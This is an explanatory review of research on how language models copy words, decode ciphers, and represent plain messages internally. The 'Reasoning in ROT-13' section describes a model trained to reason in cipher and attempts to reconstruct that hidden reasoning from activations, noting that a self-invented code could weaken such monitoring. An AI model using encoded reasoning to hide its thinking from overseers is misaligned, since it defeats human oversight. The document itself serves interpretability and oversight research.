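A high score for concept copying shows that a head carries a whole word, but the head could be carrying only the spelling. The drop in translation is better evidence of meaning, but it isn't conclusive by itself, because translation also gets worse when researchers remove function vector heads, which help a model keep track of which task it is doing. Feucht and colleagues therefore moved the outputs of each group of heads from one translation prompt to another.

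In one case, Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. The researchers patched the outputs of its concept heads into a run where it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". If the heads had carried a spelling, one would expect the output to be in Spanish or Italian. The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 heads. They found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with other languages, which fits earlier evidence that models share representations across languages. For some language pairs, patching function vector heads instead changed the output to the other prompt's language but kept the word's meaning.

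Feucht and colleagues also use the concept heads to filter activations before reading them. On their project page, they apply the heads' weights to the activation at the end of "cardinals" and then decode the result with the logit lens. The resulting words relate to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt, whereas a record of the spelling would be the same in all three cases.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested the filter on analogies, again in Llama-2-7b. For example, they subtracted the activation for Greece from the one for Athens, added the one for China, and checked whether Beijing was the nearest match. Accuracy reached 80% with the concept filter, compared with 47% without it. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes in word form, such as using "code" and "coding" to get from "dance" to "dancing".

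Together, these results satisfy the presence and use tests for the meanings of words, but the meaning of a sentence also depends on how its words relate. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model could represent what each word means without representing who bit whom. The paraphrases suggest that models represent more than single words, but OLMo's confusion about what the narrator was rereading is the kind of error we would expect if it represented the relations between words less reliably. These experiments also did not include a report test on a copied passage.

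### The comparison with deep dyslexia

Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two routes from research on human reading. According to the dual-route model, people can recognise a familiar word as a whole or convert its letters into sounds by rule, but for an unfamiliar word they need the rule. In deep dyslexia, which can follow a stroke or accident, the letter-to-sound route is damaged. Marshall and Newcombe described a patient in 1966 who read CANARY aloud as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still get from the printed word to something like its meaning, but not to its sound.

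The researchers describe removing token heads as giving the model deep dyslexia. In both cases, exact form suffers while much of the meaning remains. People with surface dyslexia, the opposite condition, can't read a word without sounding it out. A model without its concept heads is a little like this, since it can still copy tokens but does badly on tasks that depend on their meaning.

The likeness is weaker in the details, because the patient replaced single words while the models mostly reworded phrases. If the comparison held closely, a model without token heads would copy a list of words but replace a few with near-synonyms. When Feucht and colleagues tried this, Llama-2-7b turned the list into a story about a woman in hospital after an accident, her face covered in bandages. "Hospital" was on the list, and "face" may have come from "visage", so this is the closest any model came to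 the patient's errors. Llama-3-8b copied the words correctly but dropped the numbers. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia copied none of the words and wrote lines about translation and dictionaries instead.

The units also differ. Letters are nearly always smaller than words, but a common word is often a single token, so the token route can copy it whole. When the French words in the list task were single tokens, removing concept heads impaired translation less. The boundary between the routes depends partly on how a model's vocabulary divides words into tokens, which has no obvious counterpart in a human reader.

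### When the two routes disagree

The four models in the original study are small and old by current standards, and later work has mostly used other small models. Some of the best concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had copied tokens earlier in training, so the ability to carry words might develop from the simpler ability to copy tokens.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a 1-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. During training, they ignored the model's errors wherever an induction head could have supplied the right token, which was 32% of the text. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random strings. Ignoring errors at the same number of randomly chosen positions had almost no effect on copying, at least over the first quarter of training.

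Concept heads formed anyway. The model translated 6.1% of single words correctly, slightly more than the ordinary model's 4.3%, though both did poorly. Since the main results come from one training run of each kind, this small advantage matters less than the fact that the model could still translate at all. A model apparently does not have to become good at copying tokens before it can carry over whole words.

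In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for a task where the routes give different answers. They used short texts that call a technician "he" and a customer "she", then mention the technician again and leave a blank for the pronoun. They expected a concept route to retrieve the technician together with a pronoun, and a token route to repeat the most recent pronoun. They identified the heads with their own patching test, so these may not be the heads that the copying scores would select.

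In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 29 concept heads cut accuracy from 88% to 30%, while removing 29 random heads lowered it by about 7 points. On a separate set of texts, removing one token head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that a copied pronoun had been overriding the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B, however, lost no more accuracy without its concept heads than without random ones. Each test used only 50 examples.

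Even the concept route sometimes retrieved the pronoun that the model associated with technicians from training instead of the one the passage gave the technician. When Trinley and colleagues modelled the pronoun choices of ten language models, stereotypes and the most recent pronoun explained most of the choices, and the pronoun the passage gave the technician added little to the explanation. A head that carries a word's meaning can therefore retrieve the word's usual associations instead of what the passage says.

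## Does a model that decodes a cipher follow the rule or guess the message?

Unlike a model copying a passage, a model decoding a cipher has only scrambled letters in its prompt, not the words themselves. It can apply the rule to every letter, or it can work out some of the letters and fill in the rest with what a message like that would usually say.

The ciphertext "Fgnl pnyz" decodes to "Stay calm" with the same shift of 13 places as the earlier URYYB example. Someone who had decoded only "Stay _alm" could easily guess the missing letter. But the guess would be wrong if the ciphertext had been "Fgnl cnyz", which decodes to the much less likely "Stay palm".

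A program that follows the cipher's rule decodes both likely and unlikely messages correctly. If a fault made it misread one letter in fifty, it would do so equally often in both. So if a model decodes likely messages more accurately, it is using something besides the rule.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted such a difference in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so they expected it to favour likely text even when only one answer is correct.

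To test this, researchers took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. They made a less likely set by having a small language model replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, and a very unlikely set by shuffling most of the words in those altered sentences. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers encoded all the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and asked for the decoded text without any intermediate steps. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

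GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so poor spelling was not the cause. A better alternative explanation is that the model had seen common words in encoded form more often, so it recognised the code for "time" but not for "emit". It would then be remembering pairs of encoded and decoded words rather than guessing from the sentence. But the shuffled sentences contain the same words as the set they came from, so this can't easily explain a difference between those two sets.

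In another test, the researchers replaced one word in an ordinary sentence with a similar-looking word that was grammatical but unlikely, then encoded the sentence. Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 restored the original word more often than they gave the altered one. For example, GPT-4 changed "chanted" to "changed" in a sentence about people's names and security, and "otters" to "others" in one about a plan to collaborate.

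GPT-4's accuracy also depended heavily on the shift. With ordinary sentences, it scored 82% on a shift of 1, 76% on 3 and about 50% on 13, but less than 3% on every other shift. A system that had learned the general rule should be able to move letters two places if it can move them one or three. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. Tutorials often use 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

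Frequency doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from the web text they counted. In a later version covering five models, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well. This suggests a more general method, although Claude 3's accuracy still peaked at 13.

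### Why the familiar sentence wins

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule, which combines how likely a message is in general with how well it fits the ciphertext. If M is a possible message and C is the ciphertext, then

P(M | C) ∝ P(C | M) × P(M)

Here P(M) is the probability of message M before anyone sees the ciphertext C, and P(C | M) is the probability of getting C if the message is M. With a known shift, P(C | M) is 1 for the true message and 0 for all others, so P(M) doesn't affect the result. But a model that reads the letters imperfectly will also give some probability to messages that are nearly right.

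The words "chanted" and "changed" encode to "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose that the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as likely as the other beforehand, and that the model's noisy reading of the letters favours "chanted" by 10 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) The odds in favour of "changed" are then

(100 / 1) × (1 / 10) = 10 / 1

The familiar but wrong sentence is still ahead by 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. The researchers set the models to pick the highest-scoring token each time, so a model with these odds would write "changed" on every attempt. It would need to read the letters more accurately to get the answer right. If the letters favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the true sentence would lead by 10 to 1.

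At the other extreme, a model may be so bad at a particular shift that the encoded letters barely help it choose between possible messages. It then falls back on text that is likely in general, such as a famous quotation. When GPT-4 tried to decode a shift-10 encoding of a sentence about a professor who had founded a university and a newspaper, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech.

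The account fits some other errors less well. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a political decision into one about a "decryption" and a programming language. "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so the model was not just choosing likely English. The instructions had mentioned ciphers, and that topic seems to have influenced the answer. The account could explain this error if P(M) depended on the whole prompt, but it would then be harder to use it to predict which wrong answer the model will give.

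McCoy and colleagues point out that the equation describes the pattern of errors, not the computation behind them. A model could produce this pattern without calculating any odds. For example, the encoded letters and the surrounding words could each add to a token's score, which would have the same effect because adding to scores multiplies odds.

### When the model writes out its steps

In most of these tests the model had to give the message straight away. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied what happens when a model decodes one letter per line before answering. They used all 25 shifts to encode seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly, and averaged 32% when it wrote out the steps.

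The researchers considered three influences on the result, each of which should leave its own mark:

- **Noisy reasoning.** A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips should do worse when it has further to count. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, where the model can count one place forward instead of 25 back.
- **Memorization.** A model that remembers examples from training should do best on the most common shift. Accuracy jumped at 13, even though 13 needs the most counting in either direction.
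- **Probability.** A model that favours likely answers should do better on real words than on nonsense. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of the most probable strings right and 26% of the least probable.

All three effects were statistically significant, and Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. For shifts of 20 to 23, some of GPT-4's counting errors came from moving the right number of places in the wrong direction.

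Prabhakar and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4's final answers agreed with its steps. If the steps gave S, T, A and Z, for instance, the model might still answer STAY. For two shifts, they counted how often the steps and the answer were right, out of 100 strings:

| Strings and shift | Both right | Only the steps right | Only the answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, shift of 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
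| Least probable, shift of 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| Most probable, shift of 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Least probable, shift of 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got every step right for 16 strings in each group. It therefore applied the rule to single letters no better for common words than for nonsense, and the whole difference in accuracy arose when it turned the letters into an answer. If errors in different letters were independent, getting 16% of seven-letter strings right would mean getting about 77% of letters right. A typical string would then have one or two wrong letters, which would leave "mariner" recognisable but give no way to recover "xcbrouw".

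Guessing helped a great deal with the common words in the table. It hurt with the nonsense strings at a shift of 4, where the model gave wrong answers after 14 correct sets of steps and a correct answer after only one wrong set. The researchers report that, across all the shifts, final answers were generally less accurate than the steps. At a shift of 13, memory may explain some of the correct answers that followed wrong steps, because GPT-4 could have learned to go directly from a familiar encoded word to its plain form.

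GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and kept the task otherwise the same, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. The number version has no familiar words to bias the answer, but it also doesn't require the model to know the order of the alphabet, so it is hard to say how much each difference mattered. Supplying each letter's position in the alphabet improved accuracy on the original task but didn't make it perfect.

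GPT-4 also had to write the letters down for the steps to help. When the prompt told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without steps. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model could solve the initials puzzle by writing the letters down and reading them back.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was among the first models that companies trained specifically to write out long reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it the shift cipher test from their original study. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. It did almost as well on shuffled words as GPT-4 had done on ordinary news sentences. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the message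 was unlikely.

Rare shifts had become much less of a problem with o1. On the most likely sentences, it was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13. It was less accurate with 12 only when the sentences were less likely. McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect of probability. The model may drift towards likely text as it writes each step, or it may generate several lines of reasoning and tend to select one that ends in a plausible message. The researchers could not tell which, because OpenAI did not show users the reasoning.

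Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, set a harder test. They wrote 262 passages of the kind people might want to encrypt, such as invented personal records, and encoded each with nine ciphers. The models saw three examples of plaintext with its ciphertext and had to infer the rule for themselves. An answer counted only if every character was right. The scores below are percentages:

| Model | Shift of 13 | Text reversed | Vigenère | All nine ciphers |
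|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 64 | 2 | 45 |
| o1 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 11 | 0.4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38 | 25 | 0.8 | 9 |

Low scores on the Vigenère cipher are unsurprising because the shift changes from letter to letter according to a keyword. Low scores on reversed text are more surprising because the rule is so simple. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often failed on the easier ciphers, perhaps because they overanalysed them. Some models also had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. When the prompt named the cipher, DeepSeek-R1 gained 32 percentage points, while Claude gained only 5.

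The models also guessed a lot. They often replaced words with synonyms, and both chat and reasoning models made frequent mistakes with names, which are hard to predict from context. The researchers then added noise to the 40 most predictable passages. Claude's score fell from 59% to 25%, and that of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, fell from 24% to 6%. The noise would not have affected a program that followed the rule. However, noise may also make a passage harder to reproduce exactly for other reasons, such as the way it splits into tokens, so the models' reduced ability to guess may not explain the whole drop.

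Results for newer models are harder to interpret. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in August 2026 on everyday tasks, including ten ciphers. The prompt states the rule for each cipher. In one puzzle, each letter stands for its mirror image in the alphabet, so HOZBVW decodes to SLAYED. Harder puzzles use several arithmetic steps or a shift that depends on the letter's position. The average score on the ciphers was between 50% and 60%.

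That average includes small and older models, and the best ones did better. GPT-5.5 averaged 90% over four groups of text tasks, including the ciphers, so it must have solved at least 60% of the ciphers even if it scored perfectly on the other three groups. The scores also partly reflect whether models followed the required format, because the researchers marked a correct answer wrong if it came with any extra text, and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning.

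The test misspells some target words to see whether the model restores the usual spelling, which is a good way to catch guessing. But Cummins-Mburu and colleagues don't report those items separately, so we can't tell from the averages how many errors were guesses and how many were slips in applying the rule. The models also had no tools. A model that can run code could decode the message with a short program, which would follow the rule exactly whatever the message was.

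Guessing is reasonable when nobody supplies the rule. Human codebreakers also rely on what ordinary text looks like to solve an unknown substitution cipher, in which any letter may stand for any other, and they need a lot of ciphertext to do it. In a test described in *Rashid* (2026), a language model had to undo such a cipher without knowing the original language, and then translate the text. Even when explicitly told to decode, the model based its translations essentially on word meanings and examples in the prompt.

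### Knowing what people usually write

A model that follows the rule perfectly need not represent the message at all, since decoding by rule is mechanical. Guessing requires knowledge of language, but mostly of what people usually write. By the time GPT-4 had to choose between "chanted" and "changed", it had already written the start of the sentence in plain English. Choosing "changed" required only the ability to continue an English sentence, which every language model has. The model may well have represented the meaning of the sentence it wrote, but that sentence differed from the one in the message.

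Near misses are therefore hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that GPT models often produced text close to the original without matching it exactly, and attributed this to partial comprehension. But a model that decoded most letters correctly and got a few wrong would also come close, without understanding the text.

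Misread letters can't explain the synonyms that models produced in CipherBank, because a word like "buy" shares almost no letters with "purchase". Li and colleagues think that the models decoded part of the text and inferred the rest from context. Alternatively, a model may have recovered the meaning of the word but lost its form, as Llama-2-7b did when it was run without its token induction heads and paraphrased a sentence. One could separate these explanations by encoding sentences in which the context gives no hint of the word, since a synonym there would have to come from the ciphertext.

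Some informal evidence suggests that recent models can act on a message they have decoded. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, gave several chatbots an encoded request to call the writer Christopher if they understood it. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all did so. In its visible reasoning, the DeepSeek model combined rule-following and guessing. It decoded some letters, proposed the word "understand" and then checked it letter by letter. It wrote out the whole message before deciding how to reply, so by then it was reading ordinary English. The message was also very predictable and used the most common shift.

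A stricter test would encode an unlikely message and question the model about it before the model writes any plaintext, as in the report test for URYYB. Studies of internal traces also look for the message in the activations at this stage. A researcher could encode the sentence about collaborating with otters and ask whether it mentions an animal. A model that relied on what such sentences usually contain would answer no.

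## Is the plain message present inside the model while it handles a cipher?

A model that can tell an encoded sentence mentions otters has extracted at least that much from the ciphertext. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to learn what form that information takes and when it arises. Three groups did so in 2025, with different tasks. One group had models read sentences in which other words replaced the original ones. The other two mostly studied models that already had the plain words and had to encode them, so finding the plain words inside those models is less surprising.

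### Swapping whole words

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens instead of letters. In the reversible version of their cipher, a token always gets the same replacement, and no two tokens share one. If "school" becomes "apple" once, it becomes "apple" everywhere, so a reader who works out the pairs can restore the text. In the irreversible version, the researchers draw a new replacement at random each time. "School" might then be "apple" in one sentence and "river" in the next, so a reader could not recover the original text.

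The prompt consisted of encoded examples with their correct answers, usually 20, followed by an encoded item for the model to answer. It contained no instructions or key. In one example, a phrase from a film review about sending something back to the tailor became "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody", with the answer "negative". The researchers swapped only tokens that are about equally common and, where possible, picked examples containing the same replacements as the test item.

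Both versions leave the same tokens untouched, and a model can often guess the answer from those. The researchers therefore looked at how much accuracy improved when the cipher was reversible. The table gives the improvement in percentage points:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a film review | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Judge a product review | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
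| Choose how a passage continues | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Work out which noun fills a blank | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

On product reviews, where guessing would get about half right, Llama's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 72.3%. The gap was 4.7 points with five examples in the prompt and 10.1 with fifty, as one would expect if Llama was learning the pairs from the examples. A chat-trained Llama of the same size and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which bring the total to six models, showed similar gaps. The larger model was more accurate on both versions of the cipher but did not benefit more from the reversible one.

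Fang and colleagues call the advantage small but consistent, which is fair for the reviews. The results on the other two tasks are less consistent, and one of the results they mark as statistically significant is OLMo's gain of 0.2 points, or about two questions in a thousand.

A model could make a solid gain without recovering the original words. Suppose the cipher turns "love" into "today". After a few positive reviews containing "today", the model could learn that "today" goes with the answer "positive" without connecting it to "love".

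The other tasks allow a different shortcut. In one encoded question, "titled" replaced "piano" in the description of a man sitting at the keys and in two of the four continuations, including the correct one. A model could favour those two because they repeat a word from the question. Random replacement destroys the repetition, which would lower accuracy even for a model that never worked out that "titled" stood for "piano".

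### Expecting the replacement

The same study used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B to look for more direct evidence. The researchers chose 30 common words from the product reviews and replaced each with another common word. They then applied the lens one position before each replaced word, where the model is still predicting what comes next, and compared two ranks:

rank difference = rank of the original word − rank of its replacement

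Rank 1 is the model's top prediction. In an invented example, if "school" ranks 40th and "apple" ranks 900th, the difference is 40 − 900 = −860. If "school" later drops to 60th and "apple" rises to 5th, the difference is +55. A positive difference means that the model ranks the replacement above the word that would normally go there.

With the reversible cipher, the difference went from negative to positive in the deeper layers as the model processed more occurrences of the replaced words. With random replacements, there was no trend. Fang and colleagues describe this in their abstract as evidence that models can decode the text internally, but in the body of the paper they call the trend "promising, albeit weak".

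The more cautious description is better. Decoding means getting from "apple" to "school", whereas the lens results show that the model comes to predict "apple" where ordinary text would have "school". The model may represent "school" first and then convert it to "apple", but the results do not show this.

Simple repetition could also produce the trend. The prompt contains "apple" many times in similar surroundings, which is enough for induction heads to raise its score. No replacement recurs this way in the random version, so comparing the two versions doesn't rule out repetition. A better test would read the activations at "apple" and check whether "school" appears there. The researchers tried other tools for reading the activations, but only the logit lens gave results.

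### Putting a word into cipher

Models that translate between languages often seem to pass through something close to English. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Gross, Kaya and colleagues asked whether models treat a cipher like another foreign language.

The experiment used 15 common English words and ten ciphers. In one task, the model had to encode a given word. In the other, it had to work out the word from a short definition and then encode it. The prompts included a few solved examples and told the models not to reason first. Out of 300 prompts, GPT-5 got 299 right, Qwen 3 8B got 66, Gemma 2 9B got 53 and Llama 3.1 8B got 20. Llama got none right in ROT-13, which shifts each letter 13 places, so HELLO becomes URYYB. Twelve of its 20 correct answers were in Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking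 digits.

The researchers then ran the logit lens on the three smaller models, using prompts that each model had answered correctly. When Llama turned "water" into "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. At about layer 28 it began to break into pieces, such as "wat" and "wa", and the coded characters appeared only in the last two layers. The order was the same in Qwen, with the English word at layer 32 and the coded characters in layers 35 and 36.

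In that example, "water" was already in the prompt, so the model could have copied it. The definition task is more informative because the model had to find the word. The English word again appeared in the middle layers and turned into cipher only in the last two or three. But most of this evidence for Llama comes from Leetspeak, which leaves much of a word readable.

The results were different for Base64, a code that computers use to store data as ordinary characters. Gemma got 16 of 30 prompts right, but the lens showed neither the English word nor pieces of it before the first two coded characters. A model can therefore produce correct ciphertext without the plain word showing up in the lens. Gemma may have memorised how common words look in Base64, or it may have represented the word in a form that the lens can't read.

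Gross and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, from cipher to English, which is closer to the URYYB example. The models produced the whole English word as one token, with no sign of decoding letter by letter. But each of the 15 words is a single token in the models' vocabularies, and all are common enough that a model could have seen them in encoded form, so the test can't distinguish decoding from recall.

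### Is a cipher a foreign language to the model?

To answer their original question, the researchers made a steering vector, a pattern that pushes a model towards some kind of output when they add it to the activations. They paired texts in ROT-13 with the same texts in English and took the difference between the activations. They then added this difference to Llama's activations in layers 7 to 14:

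h′ = h + s·v

where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and s sets its strength. At strengths of 0.8 and 1.0, Llama sometimes answered in languages such as Swahili, Welsh and Somali, none of which it officially supports. When the researchers averaged the model's representations of prompts in 16 languages and ten ciphers, the ciphers formed a cluster. Amharic and two Inuit languages lay near it, while German, French, Spanish and Japanese lay elsewhere. They conclude that models process many ciphers in ways parallel to translation, and that ciphers may be related to rarer languages in the Llama family.

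The Swahili and Welsh have a simpler explanation. Subtracting English from ROT-13 leaves what is specific to ROT-13, but also what ROT-13 shares with all non-English text. Adding the result could push the model away from English, so that it produces some other language. A vector made from random strings of letters would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't report one.

Llama failed on every ROT-13 prompt, which also makes it doubtful that the vector captured an ability to use the cipher. Vectors made for shifts of 7 and 21 often led the models to respond in ROT-13 or with a shift of 3 instead, much as GPT-4 had done best on familiar shifts. Steering didn't work on Qwen or Gemma. It had little effect until the vector was so strong that their output became mostly random.

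A model can also treat a cipher as a language without having the plain message. *Rashid* enciphered well-documented languages, gave each one an invented name and presented them to models as new languages, along with materials such as a dictionary. Since the models could not undo the cipher, any success had to come from learning the "new" language.

### Reasoning in ROT-13

The best evidence that plain words are present comes from a model that researchers trained to reason in cipher. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Ching Fang and Marks (2025) first asked openly available models to reason in ROT-13, but the models could not do it even when the question was about the capital of Hawaii. (Zhouxiang Fang, of the word-swapping study, is a different researcher.)

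The researchers therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, to reason in ROT-13. They collected its normal responses to tens of thousands of user prompts, converted the reasoning into ROT-13, left the final answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of the converted responses.

The researchers tested the model on 50 questions that each require two intermediate steps. One question asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, and then answer "Sacramento". After converting the encoded reasoning back to English and allowing for typos, the researchers found the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly.

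These figures are only a rough guide to how well the model reasoned, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 45 of the questions and their answers, and some of those answers are wrong. For example, the answer key lists New York as Elizabeth Blackwell's birthplace, but she was born in Bristol, England. The figures do show that the encoded text usually contained relevant reasoning, which the researchers needed before they could look for that reasoning inside the model.

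California is Pnyvsbeavn in ROT-13, and the model has to write it in several tokens. While the model is partway through such a word, the logit lens can show whether the English version is present. Fang and Marks calculated the probability the lens gave the right English word at each layer, averaged over all the encoded reasoning. This probability was low at layer 40 and highest around layer 58 of 80. So the model appears to hold the English word quite late in its computation and convert it to ciphertext in the remaining layers, as Llama did with "w4t3r".

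Probes detected the same content in much earlier layers. To make a probe for Sally Ride, the researchers recorded the model's activations on her name in plain English and subtracted its activations on random words. They then compared this pattern with the activations during the encoded reasoning. The match was closest where the encoded text mentioned her, most clearly around layer 20. The model may represent the person first, then the English word and finally the cipher. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because the probes were tested only on people and states, while the lens was tested on every word.

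### Rebuilding the transcript

Fang and Marks also tried to reconstruct all of the reasoning from the activations, without using the cipher's rule. They took the lens's top word at each position in layer 58, then removed immediate repeats and low-confidence words. The result for a question about the president in 1905 begins "so figure out capital city state where US president". A small language model turned this list into readable paragraphs, and a larger one scored them from 0 to 10 on how closely they matched the real reasoning.

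Layer 58 gave much better reconstructions than layer 40. Averaging over nearby layers hardly helped, but removing the low-confidence words clearly improved the reconstructions. For comparison, the researchers had the larger model score the raw ciphertext and transcripts from unrelated questions.

The reconstruction of the model's encoded reasoning about the Sally Ride question wrongly stated that she was born in Sacramento. The original reasoning had correctly said that she was born in California, so the answer was Sacramento, but the words from the lens included "Sally Ride was born Sacramento". The reconstruction also gave her correct year of birth, 1951, which the original reasoning never mentioned, so the small model that wrote the paragraphs must have supplied it.

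Another question concerned the secretary of state in 2009. The encoded reasoning named only Hillary Clinton, but "Cond" appeared several times in the lens. The reconstruction expanded this into a claim that Condoleezza Rice held the post that year under George W. Bush. Rice held it until January 2009, so the model may have represented her as a possible answer without writing her name. If so, a word in the lens may be an alternative that the model represented but didn't use in its message.

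Fang and Marks are careful about how far their result extends. They changed the model only lightly, using a method that adds a small correction to the weight matrices inside its layers:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix, and B and A are narrow matrices that share a dimension of only 8. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The training text was also a direct conversion of what the model would have written in English, so the easiest solution may have been to keep the original English representations and add a conversion step at the end. A model that developed its own code during training might keep less English inside, and the code might not correspond to English word by word, so such readings might be a weaker safeguard.

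### Finding a word and finding a message

Each of the three studies covers a different part of the tests for presence, use and report:

| Study | Presence | Use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Lens showed the expected replacement, not the recovered original | Models used the fixed mapping, perhaps through shortcuts | Models answered questions about encoded text slightly better when the mapping was fixed |
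| Gross and colleagues | English word appeared before the ciphertext in most cases | Steering changed the language, but nobody altered the plain word | Not tested |
| Fang and Marks | English words appeared throughout the reasoning | Nobody altered the plain words | No questions about the encoded text |

There is good evidence that the plain message is present inside the model, at least for single words and familiar ciphers, but much weaker evidence that the model uses it. Research on models that process speech has the same gap. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that text resembling a transcript emerges in the middle layers of such models, and that models with stronger signs of this text tended to be better at recalling facts in response to spoken questions. The correlation was at most 0.70, and the paper did not test whether the models use the text.

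A model can also contain more information about the plain message without giving better answers. *ALICE* (2025) describes a small family of networks designed to solve substitution ciphers. Every layer yields a guess at the whole message, which shows how the solution develops. In one version, probes on the last layer recovered the plaintext better than in the standard version, especially longer sequences, but the final answers were slightly worse.

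A model may also have all the parts of a message without putting them together. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows this with arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numerical facts and add them, writing only a row of dots before its answer. When it answered wrongly, the lens still showed both numbers but not their sum. The same could happen with an encoded sentence if the model represented each word but not how the words relate.

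The model also has to be able to use what it has recovered. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models can translate some ciphers accurately into English and still reason poorly when they have to reason in the cipher. Accurate translation therefore doesn't show that a model can draw conclusions from the words while they remain encoded.

An experiment on the ROT-13 model could test this more directly. A researcher would keep Pnyvsbeavn (California) in the written reasoning but replace the activations at every mention with those from a run about Texas. If the final answer changed from Sacramento to Austin, the model would be using the content of those activations, not just rereading the letters. If the answer stayed the same, the researcher could repeat the replacement while letting the model choose the letters itself. If it then wrote Grknf (Texas), the English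 word would affect the spelling, but there would be no evidence that the later reasoning depended on it.

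## Does translation pass through meaning?

A program can decode ROT-13 without any knowledge of the world, but translation requires such knowledge, as Bar-Hillel (1960) argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. French has separate words for these, *stylo* and *parc*, so a translator into French has to choose.

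The story doesn't mention sizes, but readers immediately take "pen" to mean the enclosure because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that one could settle the sense of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, and that Weaver was wrong to assume it would work for a computer.

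Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He thought the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as hardly worth discussing. He added that people know far more facts than they store. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

Bar-Hillel's argument predicts that a program without knowledge of the world will mistranslate some sentences that any reader finds easy, so a system that reliably translates such sentences correctly, including new ones, must have that knowledge or something that serves the same function. This can be true even if he was wrong to think that nobody could build such a system. He also conceded that these sentences might be rare in some kinds of text, so a high average translation score is weak evidence that a system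 has the knowledge.

### Do word statistics escape the argument?

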